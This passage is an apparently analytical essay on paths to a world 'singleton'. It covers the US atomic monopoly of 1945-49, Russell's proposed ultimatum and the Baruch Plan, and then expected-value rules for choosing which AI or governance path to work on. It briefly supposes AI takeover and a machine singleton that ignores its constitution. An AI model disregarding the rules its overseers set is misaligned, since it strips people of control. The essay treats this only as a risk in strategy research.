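### Calls for war and for an ultimatum

Striking first had many supporters. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The military analyst George Eliot wanted to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the American plan for international control. James Burnham, a political scientist, hoped to bring down the Soviet state by subversion, with air strikes on military targets if that failed. Gentile, writing about postwar military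 planning, finds that leaders were often cryptic when they advocated preventive war, because it went against the American ideal of never striking first.

Most of these people wanted to stop a rival, but the philosopher Bertrand Russell is more relevant here because he wanted a world government. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) quotes a private letter of 1 September 1945 in which Russell wrote that the world could be saved only if the United States made war on Russia within two years and established a world empire with the atomic bomb. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" this.

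Within weeks he was advocating something close to it. In October 1945, he proposed a confederation led by the United States and argued that war would be justified if the Soviet Union, after time to consider, refused to join. In December 1947, he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong enough alliance could order Russia to join or face war. He thought Russia would probably give in, and that if it didn't, the world might survive the war and emerge with the single government it needed. By May 1948, he no longer expected the Russians to yield without a war, as he wrote to a correspondent, Walter Marseille, but he still supported the ultimatum.

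Scholars disagree about what to call this policy. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, calls it a conditional threat of war meant to prevent one. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, holds that Russell did call for preventive war. Perkins takes a middle view, that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war but in most of his statements expected the threat to be enough. Russell denied in 1953 that he had supported a preventive atomic war, but in a 1959 interview quoted in The Spectator (1996), he said the claim was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it.

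The condition matters a great deal in judging Russell, since someone who expects a threat to work is not asking for a war. It matters less in judging whether the path was feasible. Russell said in the same interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called", so his ultimatum still depended on the West being able to win a war.

Russell made his best-known remarks at a talk at Westminster School in November 1948, in answer to a question about Britain's chances of surviving another war. He named three alternatives if Russia's aggressive policy continued: war before Russia had the bomb, war afterwards, and submission. He clearly preferred the first. The talk itself recommended strengthening the Western alliance until the Russians saw that they could not fight successfully, but Nigel Lawson, a pupil who later became Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, remembered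 Russell's answer as a call for a nuclear attack.

Writers often quote the mathematician John von Neumann alongside Russell. He supposedly said that if somebody proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they proposed today at five o'clock, he would ask why not at one. Blitz traces the remark through two later books to "Passing of a Great Mind" (Blair 1957), an obituary in *Life* magazine, so von Neumann had no chance to confirm or correct it. Later writers date the remark to 1950, when the monopoly was already over. It is therefore poor evidence of what he recommended during these four years. Unlike Russell's ultimatum, it also gives the Soviet Union no way to avoid the attack and includes no plan for governing the world afterward.

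### Bombs, bombers and war plans

The United States had few atomic bombs in the early years of its monopoly, with two at the end of 1945 and nine in the middle of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe give 13 for the end of 1947, 50 for 1948 and more than 100 for 1949. In September 1945, air force planners had estimated that a war against the Soviet Union would take at least 123 bombs and preferably 466. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought these numbers were too high, but the stockpile was far below even the lower estimate for most of the monopoly.

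The bombs were not ready to drop, either. By most accounts, a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and as late as 1948 only about thirty B-29 bombers could carry them, all from one unit in New Mexico. American planners also knew so little about the Soviet Union that they struggled to choose targets.

The war plans required more bombs than the United States had. According to *How the West Almost Turned the Cold War Hot*, a popular history, the Broiler plan of 1947 called for destroying 24 Soviet cities when the United States had 13 bombs. The Halfmoon plan of 1948 and its revision, Trojan, raised the number of cities to 70. Even at one bomb per city, that would have taken 20 more bombs than were in the 1948 stockpile.

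Perkins describes Broiler and Trojan as plans for a surprise nuclear attack, but this seems to be wrong for Trojan. The official evaluation of Trojan's air offensive describes the plan as one for a war that Soviet aggression had already forced on the United States. Generals who wanted to strike first could have used the same target lists, but the plan is not evidence that the government intended to strike first.

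### What an attack would have achieved

In October 1948, the Secretary of Defense asked how much damage the planned atomic offensive would do. Six officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon answered in May 1949 with *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). They considered the opening phase of the war plan Trojan, in which bombers would attack 70 urban areas in about 30 days. They assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because a separate study was examining delivery.

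On that generous assumption, they expected Soviet industrial capacity to fall by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. The attack might kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties, in cities with a total population of about 28 million. Aviation fuel would soon run short. But the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' hold on the people, most of whom would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would weaken only afterwards, as fuel and equipment ran out.

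The Soviet Union had just lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths from the bombing, and had still won. If only half the bombs had reached their targets, and damage had fallen in proportion, it would have lost 15 to 20 per cent of its industry.

The committee still described an early atomic offensive as the only quick way to do serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and expected it to make the work of other Allied forces much easier. The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly accepted the conclusions, but they doubted that anyone could firmly predict the psychological effects and pointed out that some industries, such as oil, would suffer much more than the average. The evaluation implies that armies would have had to follow the bombs, not that the United States would have lost a war. But the United States had sent most of its army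 home. The West had about 775,000 soldiers in continental Western Europe, including the occupation forces in Germany and Austria, while the Soviet Union still had 175 divisions. Zaidi and Dafoe crudely estimate that in a general war, Soviet forces would probably have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year, and that millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or more of America's allies and tens of thousands of American troops would have died.

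Whether the path was feasible depends on what it was supposed to achieve. The most modest aim was to delay the Soviet bomb, but the Americans did not know the locations of most of the facilities they would have had to destroy. Ruling the world would have required them to defeat the Soviet Union, occupy a sixth of the Earth's land, and then keep every other country, including their allies, from building bombs. This may have been technically reachable, since it broke no law of nature and the American economy could perhaps have supported it after several years of rearmament. But with the forces of 1947, it was unlikely to succeed if tried. By 1949, the stockpile was much larger, but the monopoly had only months left.

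An ultimatum might have succeeded without a war, so it could have been feasible even though conquest was not. Suppose there was a 40 per cent chance that Stalin would give in and, if he refused, a 30 per cent chance that the United States would win a war decisively enough to impose a world government. The chance of success is then

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58

or 58 per cent. If the chance that he would give in was only 5 per cent, the total falls to about 34 per cent. Russell's policy therefore depended heavily on how Stalin would react, and what historians have learned is discouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive effects and thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. The diplomat George Kennan had also warned in 1947 that open threats could leave the Soviet leaders unable to back down even if they wanted to, because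 they cared about their prestige.

Even people who wanted a war would have had trouble deciding when to start it. Each year's delay made an American attack stronger, since the stockpile nearly quadrupled between 1947 and 1948 and at least doubled in the following year. The best moment to attack would have been just before the Soviet Union got its own bomb, but nobody in Washington knew when that would be. One early war plan, Pincher, assumed that the monopoly would most probably last until 1956. Anyone who believed this could reasonably have decided to wait, but the monopoly ended seven years earlier, in 1949.

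### Why no attack came

Historians disagree about whether the United States could have exploited its atomic monopoly but chose not to. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, treats the monopoly as an advantage that the country failed to exploit, and suggests that the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. It also mentions Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, which made containing him look like a reasonable alternative to war.

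Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on American military weakness. They think the armed forces were too small to defeat the Soviet Union, and that it is unclear whether the United States could have carried out an effective preventive strike at all. Perkins, who defends Russell on most points, accepts Lackey's criticism that Russell had his facts wrong about whether the West could win. Zaidi and Dafoe think capability was only part of the explanation, because the public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and some policymakers thought aggression was contrary to American principles. They also suspect that a strike would have become a realistic option if officials had known more about the Soviet programme and been more alarmed by it.

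Because officials badly underestimated Soviet scientists, they were not alarmed. Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked enough high-grade uranium and could not exploit poorer ore quickly. Many policymakers were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. A government that leaves a rival alone because it expects to stay ahead is showing little restraint, and it may act against the rival as soon as it learns that it was wrong.

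American public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when people knew that the Soviet Union had the bomb. The government still rejected the idea. Blitz quotes the national security document NSC-68, of April 1950, which objected that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that even a victory would make it difficult to create a satisfactory international order afterwards. The moral objection survived when overconfidence no longer supported it, which suggests that it was genuine. By then, however, the Soviet Union might have been able to retaliate with atomic bombs, so the government also had a stronger practical reason to refuse.

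The monopoly doesn't refute the premise that parties will try any path that is likely to succeed and whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks, because this path probably met neither condition. It also gives the premise little support, because the American government had both practical and moral reasons not to attack, and nobody can say what it would have done with 500 bombs and a reliable map of Soviet atomic sites.

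### The attempt at international control

The slower path began before the bomb was finished. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate international control. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, advised sharing scientific information under international inspection. They warned that other countries could catch up within four years, a more accurate forecast than most officials made later.

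The most detailed scheme was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, drafted mainly by consultants under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspection alone could not work, so they proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and other fissionable materials and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries would run only safer activities, such as generating power. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no single state would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the scheme as relying on transparency and cooperative security rather than immediate punishment.

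President Truman then put Bernard Baruch, a financier, in charge of the negotiations, and Baruch made the scheme much tougher. He presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
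| Main method | An international authority owns all fissionable material and dangerous plants | The authority owns dangerous plants and inspects or licenses private industry | Countries ban atomic weapons by treaty |
| First steps | States give up information gradually | The Soviet Union allows a survey of its resources | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
| American bombs | Handed over last | Handed over last | Destroyed almost at once |
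| Dealing with cheats | Countries hold a balance of atomic plants | Swift punishment with no veto, possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto remains |

None of these plans would have created a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because countries would have kept control of their taxes, territory and ordinary armies. But under Baruch's version, an international body could have stopped any country from acquiring the most powerful weapon. The body would then have had much of the first power in Bostrom's definition, the ability to put down threats to its supremacy, and could have used it to gain more power.

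The talks had little chance of success after the first few weeks. By mid-1946, the American government had given up what hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme. In December, ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan an early and serious attempt at control, while some historians think Baruch designed it as a propaganda ploy. Different Americans probably had different motives. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that those who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report believed it could work, while Baruch's team supported control only if the United States made no substantial concessions.

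### Whether keeping the bomb prevented agreement

Under the American proposals, the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report did not specify when it would stop making more. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, raised much the same objection in Washington. He argued that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the Americans did not know about its scientific progress and its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

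This ignorance also protected the Soviet Union from attack. Foreign inspectors would have found the facilities that American planners could not locate. As long as the United States had bombs and some of its generals wanted to drop them, each step towards international control would also have made a preventive strike easier. The possibility of a preventive strike, the faster path, therefore obstructed international control, the slower one, even though the United States never carried out a strike.

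A simple example shows why changing the order of the steps was not enough. Suppose each side values the world without an agreement at 50 and a completed agreement at 80. If it makes the first major concession and the other side then backs out, its position is worth 20. Let *p* be the chance that the other side keeps its word. Going first is worthwhile only if

80*p* + 20(1 − *p*) > 50

which requires *p* to be above one half. In 1946, neither government trusted the other that much. The Baruch Plan put most of the early risk on the Soviet Union, while Gromyko's proposal put it on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs while the Soviet army remained in central Europe. Smaller steps would have helped with some concessions, since a country could hand over its bombs a few at a time. But once inspectors have seen a secret plant, its owner can't make it secret again.

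The monopoly helped negotiations in one respect, because without the bomb the United States would have had nothing to offer in a cooperative deal. James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union more compliant. He accepted a cooperative plan in late 1945 after finding that it didn't.

Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each probably enough to produce the failure. Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945, and he opposed foreign inspections because he feared they could expose his regime's secrets and weaken it. Many American officials thought they needed atomic weapons to defend Europe, or valued the bomb as "the winning weapon" in diplomacy. Disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran were destroying what trust remained, and the discovery of Soviet atomic spies may have damaged it further.

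The Americans also made mistakes. Their experts hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it, but this did not work. Baruch insisted on abolishing the Security Council veto for atomic matters, although Wallace pointed out that a veto could not stop countries from going to war against a state that broke the treaty. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the talks.

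Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, which suggests that an earlier American handover would have made no difference. But he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his, which suggests that American retention was part of Stalin's reason. Historians know much less about decisions in Moscow than in Washington, so it's hard to say how large a part. On the available evidence, Stalin would probably have rejected any American plan that let the United States keep the bomb until the end, for that reason alone. Giving it up sooner would have removed that objection, but Stalin was also hostile to inspectors, and no American government would have agreed to a plan without them.

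### What the Soviet test closed off

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly and the prospect of the short, one-sided atomic war that Russell had imagined, but the United States remained far ahead. By the usual estimates, it had about 300 bombs in 1950 and the Soviet Union about five, so an American attack that year would have been stronger than any during the monopoly. But the United States now had to find and destroy every Soviet bomb or risk losing a city. This risk grew as the Soviet Union built more bombs and better bombers, so the path to conquest closed over several years.

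The Soviet test in 1949 also made the cooperative path harder. In 1946, an international authority would have had to take bombs from one government and stop others from making them, but after the test it would have had to disarm two governments hostile to each other. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that the test effectively ended the chance of creating a central atomic authority. The United Nations dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has much weaker powers than Baruch or Oppenheimer had proposed.

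The end of the monopoly may nevertheless have made smaller agreements easier. Zaidi and Dafoe list equality in both nuclear and conventional forces among the conditions that might have allowed a deal in the 1940s, because the two sides could then have exchanged similar concessions. In 1972, when their arsenals were much closer in strength, the superpowers agreed to limit some of their weapons. Those agreements helped the two rivals live with each other but gave no common authority power over them.

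### How much one case can show

Four years without an attack are weak evidence of how likely one was. If the chance of a preventive war was 10 per cent a year, the chance that all four years would pass without one was 66 per cent. At 25 per cent a year, it was still 32 per cent. The evidence makes an extremely high risk unlikely, but it is consistent with anything from firm restraint to considerable luck.

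The failure of the talks is not conclusive either. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the period is a single observation, whose outcome one large shock might have changed. For example, one historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore recommend studying how people made decisions during the period instead of relying on how it ended.

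Neither path produced a singleton, so the case cannot show whether the first singleton would have shut out later ones or how long it would have lasted. It also concerns a weapon that could destroy cities but not occupy or govern them. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas there is no obvious point beyond which more AI stops being useful. A state with machines that could fight, police and administer might not need the large human armies that the United States lacked in 1947.

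## Which paths deserve effort

A path that probably won't come first can still be the best one to work on. A forecaster only has to estimate how likely each path is to come first, but someone deciding where to spend money or time also has to ask how much difference she could make to each. She may be able to make more difference to a path with a 23 per cent chance of coming first than to the likelier one.

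The essay *Timelines to what?* argues that AI forecasts should usually count the years until someone makes the most important decisions, because people's ability to shape the outcome matters, not only what AI can do. The same applies to paths to a singleton. If governments will write a federation's charter in 2035 but the federation won't rule the world until 2060, anyone who hopes to influence the charter has to do so by 2035.

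### A rule for dividing effort

The value of effort on a path is the probability that the path comes first, multiplied by the improvement that the effort makes if it does. One way to measure the improvement is in percentage points added to the chance that the resulting singleton is good. In the earlier race between a path with an arrival rate of 10 per cent a year and one with a rate of 3 per cent, the faster path has a 77 per cent chance of coming first. If a year's work could improve the faster path by 1 point or the slower one by 5 points, the expected gains are:

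- 0.77 × 1 = 0.77 points for work on the faster path
- 0.23 × 5 = 1.15 points for work on the slower path

The slower path is the better choice here, although it comes first less than a quarter of the time. The two would be equally good choices if the work improved the slower path by about 3.3 points. If the slower path had only a 2 per cent chance of coming first, work on it would have to achieve 49 times as much as the same work on the faster path to be equally worthwhile, and Hoffman's advice to ignore it would usually be sound.

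A year's work may well achieve more on a slower path, because fewer people are working on it and its institutions are not yet settled. A laboratory about to finish its machine has little time to take advice. But work on a distant path is more likely to be wasted, since nobody can be sure what its problems will be.

Even the path with the better return rarely deserves all the effort, because the first few researchers on a path usually achieve more than the next few. For example, suppose the improvement grows with the square root of the effort, and the figures of 1 and 5 points are for spending the whole budget on one path. The best split is then about 31 per cent of the budget for the faster path and 69 per cent for the slower one, which gives a total gain of 1.38 points, compared with 1.15 from spending everything on the slower path.

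### Effort that changes which path wins

The simple rule assumes that the work leaves the odds alone. In practice, people who improve a path often make it quicker or more attractive too. Let *p* be the path's present chance of coming first, *d* the improvement, and *q* the rise in its chance. Let *v* be the path's value before the work and *w* the value of the path it displaces. The gain is then

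*pd* + *q*(*v* + *d* − *w*)

The first term is the simple rule, and the second is the value of replacing one singleton with another.

Suppose the faster path's singleton has a 50 per cent chance of being good and the slower path's has a 60 per cent chance. Work on the slower path raises its 60 per cent to 65 and its chance of coming first from 23 to 25 per cent. The overall chance of a good singleton then rises by 0.23 × 5 + 0.02 × (65 − 50), or 1.45 points. If the slower path's singleton started with only a 30 per cent chance of being good, the same work would add 0.85 points, because it would sometimes replace a better singleton with a worse one. If the work also raised that path's chance of coming first to 33 per cent instead of 25, the overall chance would fall by 0.35 points.

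The correction can also reduce the value of work on the faster path. Suppose safety research improves that path by 1 point but also makes the machines easier to sell, which raises the path's arrival rate from 10 to 12 per cent a year. Its chance of coming first rises from 77 to 80 per cent, which makes the slower path less likely to come first, even though that path is still 9 points better after the research. The expected gain from the research falls from 0.77 to about 0.49 points. A full calculation would also include the risks people face while they wait for any singleton, since the arrival rates affect how long they wait.

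Some effort has value only because it changes the odds of whose singleton forms. Hoffman describes an agent that expects a singleton it would dislike and invests heavily to pre-empt it with one of its own. If two powers each rate their own rule at 80 and the other's at 20, moving the odds by five percentage points looks worth 3 to either of them. But if both invest equally, the odds end up where they started, and both have used resources to speed up the race.

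He also mentions a less demanding option: persuading the leading projects to build AI that satisfies the agent's goals. This improves the path most likely to win without making anyone else a contender. He thought most campaigning for AI safety at the time took this approach.

### Forethought's comparison of early and late dates

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor apply similar reasoning to dates. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They use "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy in a given scenario. Some people think early dates offer more leverage because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. MacAskill and Taylor examine only leverage, not how likely each date is.

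They picture the value of the future as the area of a rectangle. One side is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and the other is how good the future will be if people avoid one. Work against takeover is worth the reduction in risk times the value of the future it saves. Work on other problems, such as coups, is worth the improvement in that future times the chance of avoiding takeover. If one piece of work does both, they add the two gains, multiplying the improvement by the new, higher chance. For example, raising the chance from 60 to 62 per cent and the value from 50 to 53 gains 0.02 × 50 + 0.62 × 3, or 2.86. The corrected effort rule gives the same answer when the displaced outcome is worth nothing.

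To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, each of them multiplied four probabilities: that the world avoids rule by fewer than 20 people, that it avoids other catastrophes, that power goes to people with good enough values, and that those people avoid settling on mistaken values and strike good bargains with others.

| Full automation by the end of | Value of the future, MacAskill | Value of the future, Mia Taylor |
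|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.044 | 0.21 |
| 2035 | 0.068 | 0.27 |
| 2045 | 0.043 | 0.14 |

Their figures differ by a factor of three to five, mostly because MacAskill is much less hopeful about the values of the people in charge. But both rate the 2035 future highest, at about 30 to 50 per cent above the 2027 one. They rate earlier dates lower mainly because a very small group is more likely to seize power, and later dates lower mainly because China is more likely to lead. Mia Taylor's four estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, so by her figures the 2035 future is about 75 per cent better than the 2045 one, not 93 per cent as the note states.

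A researcher who could cut takeover risk by one point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. MacAskill and Mia Taylor find it plausible that experienced people who can start at once could do this. They are more doubtful about funders, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. Later dates also give resources time to grow. They estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, which would multiply its resources by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, they tentatively favour dates more than ten years away, since takeover is then less likely to make the work pointless.

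Forethought labels the piece a rough research note, and they describe several of the inputs as "illegible guesses". They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 future first. Before doing the calculations, they had expected late dates to look best. They consider the method most important. It accounts for both the reduction in risk and the value of what that reduction saves.

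That method carries over well to paths, since only one path can come first, just as full automation can have only one date. It also shows that improving one part of a path is worth little if the path is likely to fail for another reason. For example, a better constitution for a machine singleton does no good if the machine ignores it. If the better constitution would add 10 points with a machine that obeys, and there is a one in five chance that the machine will obey, the expected improvement is only 2 points.

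The estimates don't apply to paths that don't involve AI, because a federation that formed without it would face other dangers. Leaving probability aside is also harder to justify for paths. Few people can do much about when AI research becomes automated, but supporters of a path are usually trying to make it more likely. Dates also come in order, so people who prepare for 2027 can turn to 2035 if nothing happens, but several paths may be under way at once, and a person who works on the wrong one may never get a second chance.

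### Professor Procrastinate

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that whoever starts on a path will finish it. Moral philosophers disagree about what to do when that is false. The standard example comes from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986), which adapted an earlier case by Holly Smith. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst result. If he declines, someone else will write a review that is less good than the one he could write.

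Actualists think he should say no, because they judge each choice by what would follow it. Possibilists think he should say yes, because saying yes is part of the best series of actions open to him. They agree about the facts, including that he *could* write the review, but disagree about whether his future laziness should affect what he ought to do now.

The main objection to possibilism is that acting on it can bring about the worst outcome. In a version of the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student depends on a professor's comments and will commit suicide if they never come. Possibilists hold that the professor ought to agree to write the comments, even though he won't write them. They usually reply that he also has a conditional duty to refuse, given that he won't write them.

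Actualism seems to let people off too easily, since the professor escapes a duty just by being lazy. The encyclopedia gives a more disturbing example. A murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. Actualists have to say that he should kill the one person today.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they try to keep something of both views. They think the professor ought to say no, and also ought to say yes and then write the review. He can't do both, but they argue that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he said yes and wrote the review, he would have had no duty to refuse, because that duty depends on his not writing the review if he says yes.

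This works only if there is a definite fact about what he would do. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) points out that if he is merely very unlikely to write the review, that remains true even if he ends up writing it. The essay concludes that he should say no. A planner choosing between paths is nearly always in this position, since she knows only probabilities.

### When other people will abandon the better path

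Consider a planner who runs a large foundation. She could support a world federation, which she thinks is the best path, or try to improve the AI projects that most governments actually back. She rates a completed federation at 90 and an improved AI path at 60. If she supports the federation and the governments give up halfway, she will have neglected the AI projects in the meantime, and she rates that outcome at 10. Supporting the federation is better only if

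90*c* + 10(1 − *c*) > 60

where *c* is the chance that the governments finish it. That requires *c* to be above 62.5 per cent. If she expects them to give up, an actualist would advise her to work on the AI projects.

Both schools would tell the planner to treat the governments' likely desertion of the federation as a fact about the world, because she doesn't control the governments. Woodard explains in *What's wrong with possibilism* that possibilists ignore only the agent's *own* future failings. When the later choice belongs to somebody else, they too go by what that person would do. The schools disagree only if the planner is the one who would lose interest, for example if she would stop paying once the talks became dull.

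It isn't always clear who counts as the same agent. A government that signs a treaty may be replaced by one that opposes the treaty. This is Professor Procrastinate's problem if the state is one agent that persists through elections. Alternatively, each government can be treated as a separate agent, so the present one has to predict what its successor will do. This second description is usually safer for planning, because ministers can't fulfil their promises once they are out of office.

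Holly Smith's later work and the views that followed it, known as securitism, suggest a more practical test. On these views, an agent's options are roughly the courses of action she could make sure of by forming the right intentions now. The planner might not trust herself to keep paying for ten years, but she could put the money in an irrevocable trust. Her continued support would then be one of her options, but the governments' support still would not.

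The planner's support may also make the governments more likely to finish the federation, so she should judge that path by their chance of finishing it with her support. If her money for inspectors and legal drafting raised the chance from 30 to 65 per cent, supporting the federation would be worth 62, slightly more than working on the AI projects, and an actualist would tell her to support it. If others would abandon a path only because people like her had left it, predicting that they will abandon it is a poor reason for her to leave.

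In *What Are We to Do?*, Mellor and Shea examine how a group's duties can differ from its members' duties. In one example, Amy and Brad have each booked a day at a spa and won't visit their grandmother, who becomes confused if two relatives come on the same day. Each ought to visit, given that the other won't, but it is false that both ought to. Two foundations could be in the same position if each learned that nobody was paying for a peace conference. Each would have good reason to organise one, but two rival conferences might be worse than none. So a planner who chooses a path because others neglect it should find out whether anyone else is about to make the same choice.

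The reverse also happens. Estlund's two doctors ought to operate together, although neither should begin alone. Similarly, the governments and foundations together might have a duty to build the federation even though none of them has a duty to start. Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, goes further, arguing that a person sometimes has a reason to do her part in a good joint project even if the others won't cooperate. Such a reason might settle a close decision for the planner, but acting on it would be hard to defend when the abandoned project is worth 10 and the alternative 60.

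A planner who gives up on the better path can still blame the people who made it hopeless. Shea, in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack*, defends the familiar reasoning "he should do it, but he won't, so I should do something about it." The judgement that he should do it still holds after I conclude that I should act. Likewise, the planner can work on the AI projects and keep saying publicly that the governments ought to build the federation, which might persuade some of them.

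### Work that helps on many paths

Some work is useful whichever path comes first. In the earlier race, work that adds 1.5 points to both paths gains 1.5 points whatever the odds, compared with 1.15 from working only on the slower path. It is also safer if the forecast is wrong. If the faster path's real chance of coming first were 95 per cent, working only on the slower path would gain just 0.25 points.

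Hoffman suggested in 2016 that a singleton and a multipolar world might call for different safety work. If one machine will rule, the only problem worth solving may be how to give it values compatible with human survival. If there will be many, institutions that keep rewarding cooperation with humans may matter more. Jessica Taylor questioned this division in the comments, concluding that both solutions seem to work in both cases. She argued that a method for making several superintelligent machines cooperate with people could also make a single machine act on people's behalf, and that a group with a large lead could even build its one system out of many machines that cooperate this way. She also argued that if people knew how to make a machine act for one person, they could give one to every person or group, and the machines would cooperate to serve everyone.

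Hoffman found the first half of this plausible but far from certain. He compared it with modern capitalism, whose bad effects get much worse when firms form a monopoly or collude. He gave the example of big firms that are each watched by AI assistants rented out by their rivals. That arrangement would not protect people from a single owner, because it depends on there being several firms.

Taylor's argument is stronger for technical work than for institutions. Knowing how to make a machine follow its owner's wishes is useful on almost any path that involves AI, but it doesn't determine who the owner will be. The group with a large lead would still have to choose to serve everyone, and in her other case somebody would have to hand out the machines. Work on sharing power may therefore need to differ between paths even when the engineering is the same. For example, an agreement among rival firms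 that adds 5 points if several of them survive, and nothing if one conquers the rest, is worth 5 points times the chance that several survive.

Taylor thought the main difference between the two outcomes was how efficient a safety method has to be. A small group that is far ahead can use a slow and wasteful one. A project 64 times as capable as its nearest rival could accept a method that makes its machine ten times less capable and still be more than six times ahead, while a project with a fourfold advantage would fall behind. Hoffman agreed that a large lead gives a project time for complicated manoeuvres, which he thought safety would probably require.

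Making a safe method faster to use can be worth as much as inventing a better one. If a method adds 10 points but only a project with a very large lead has time to use it, and such a project comes first 30 per cent of the time, the method is worth 3 points. If researchers made it fast enough that the winning project could use it 80 per cent of the time, it would be worth 8.
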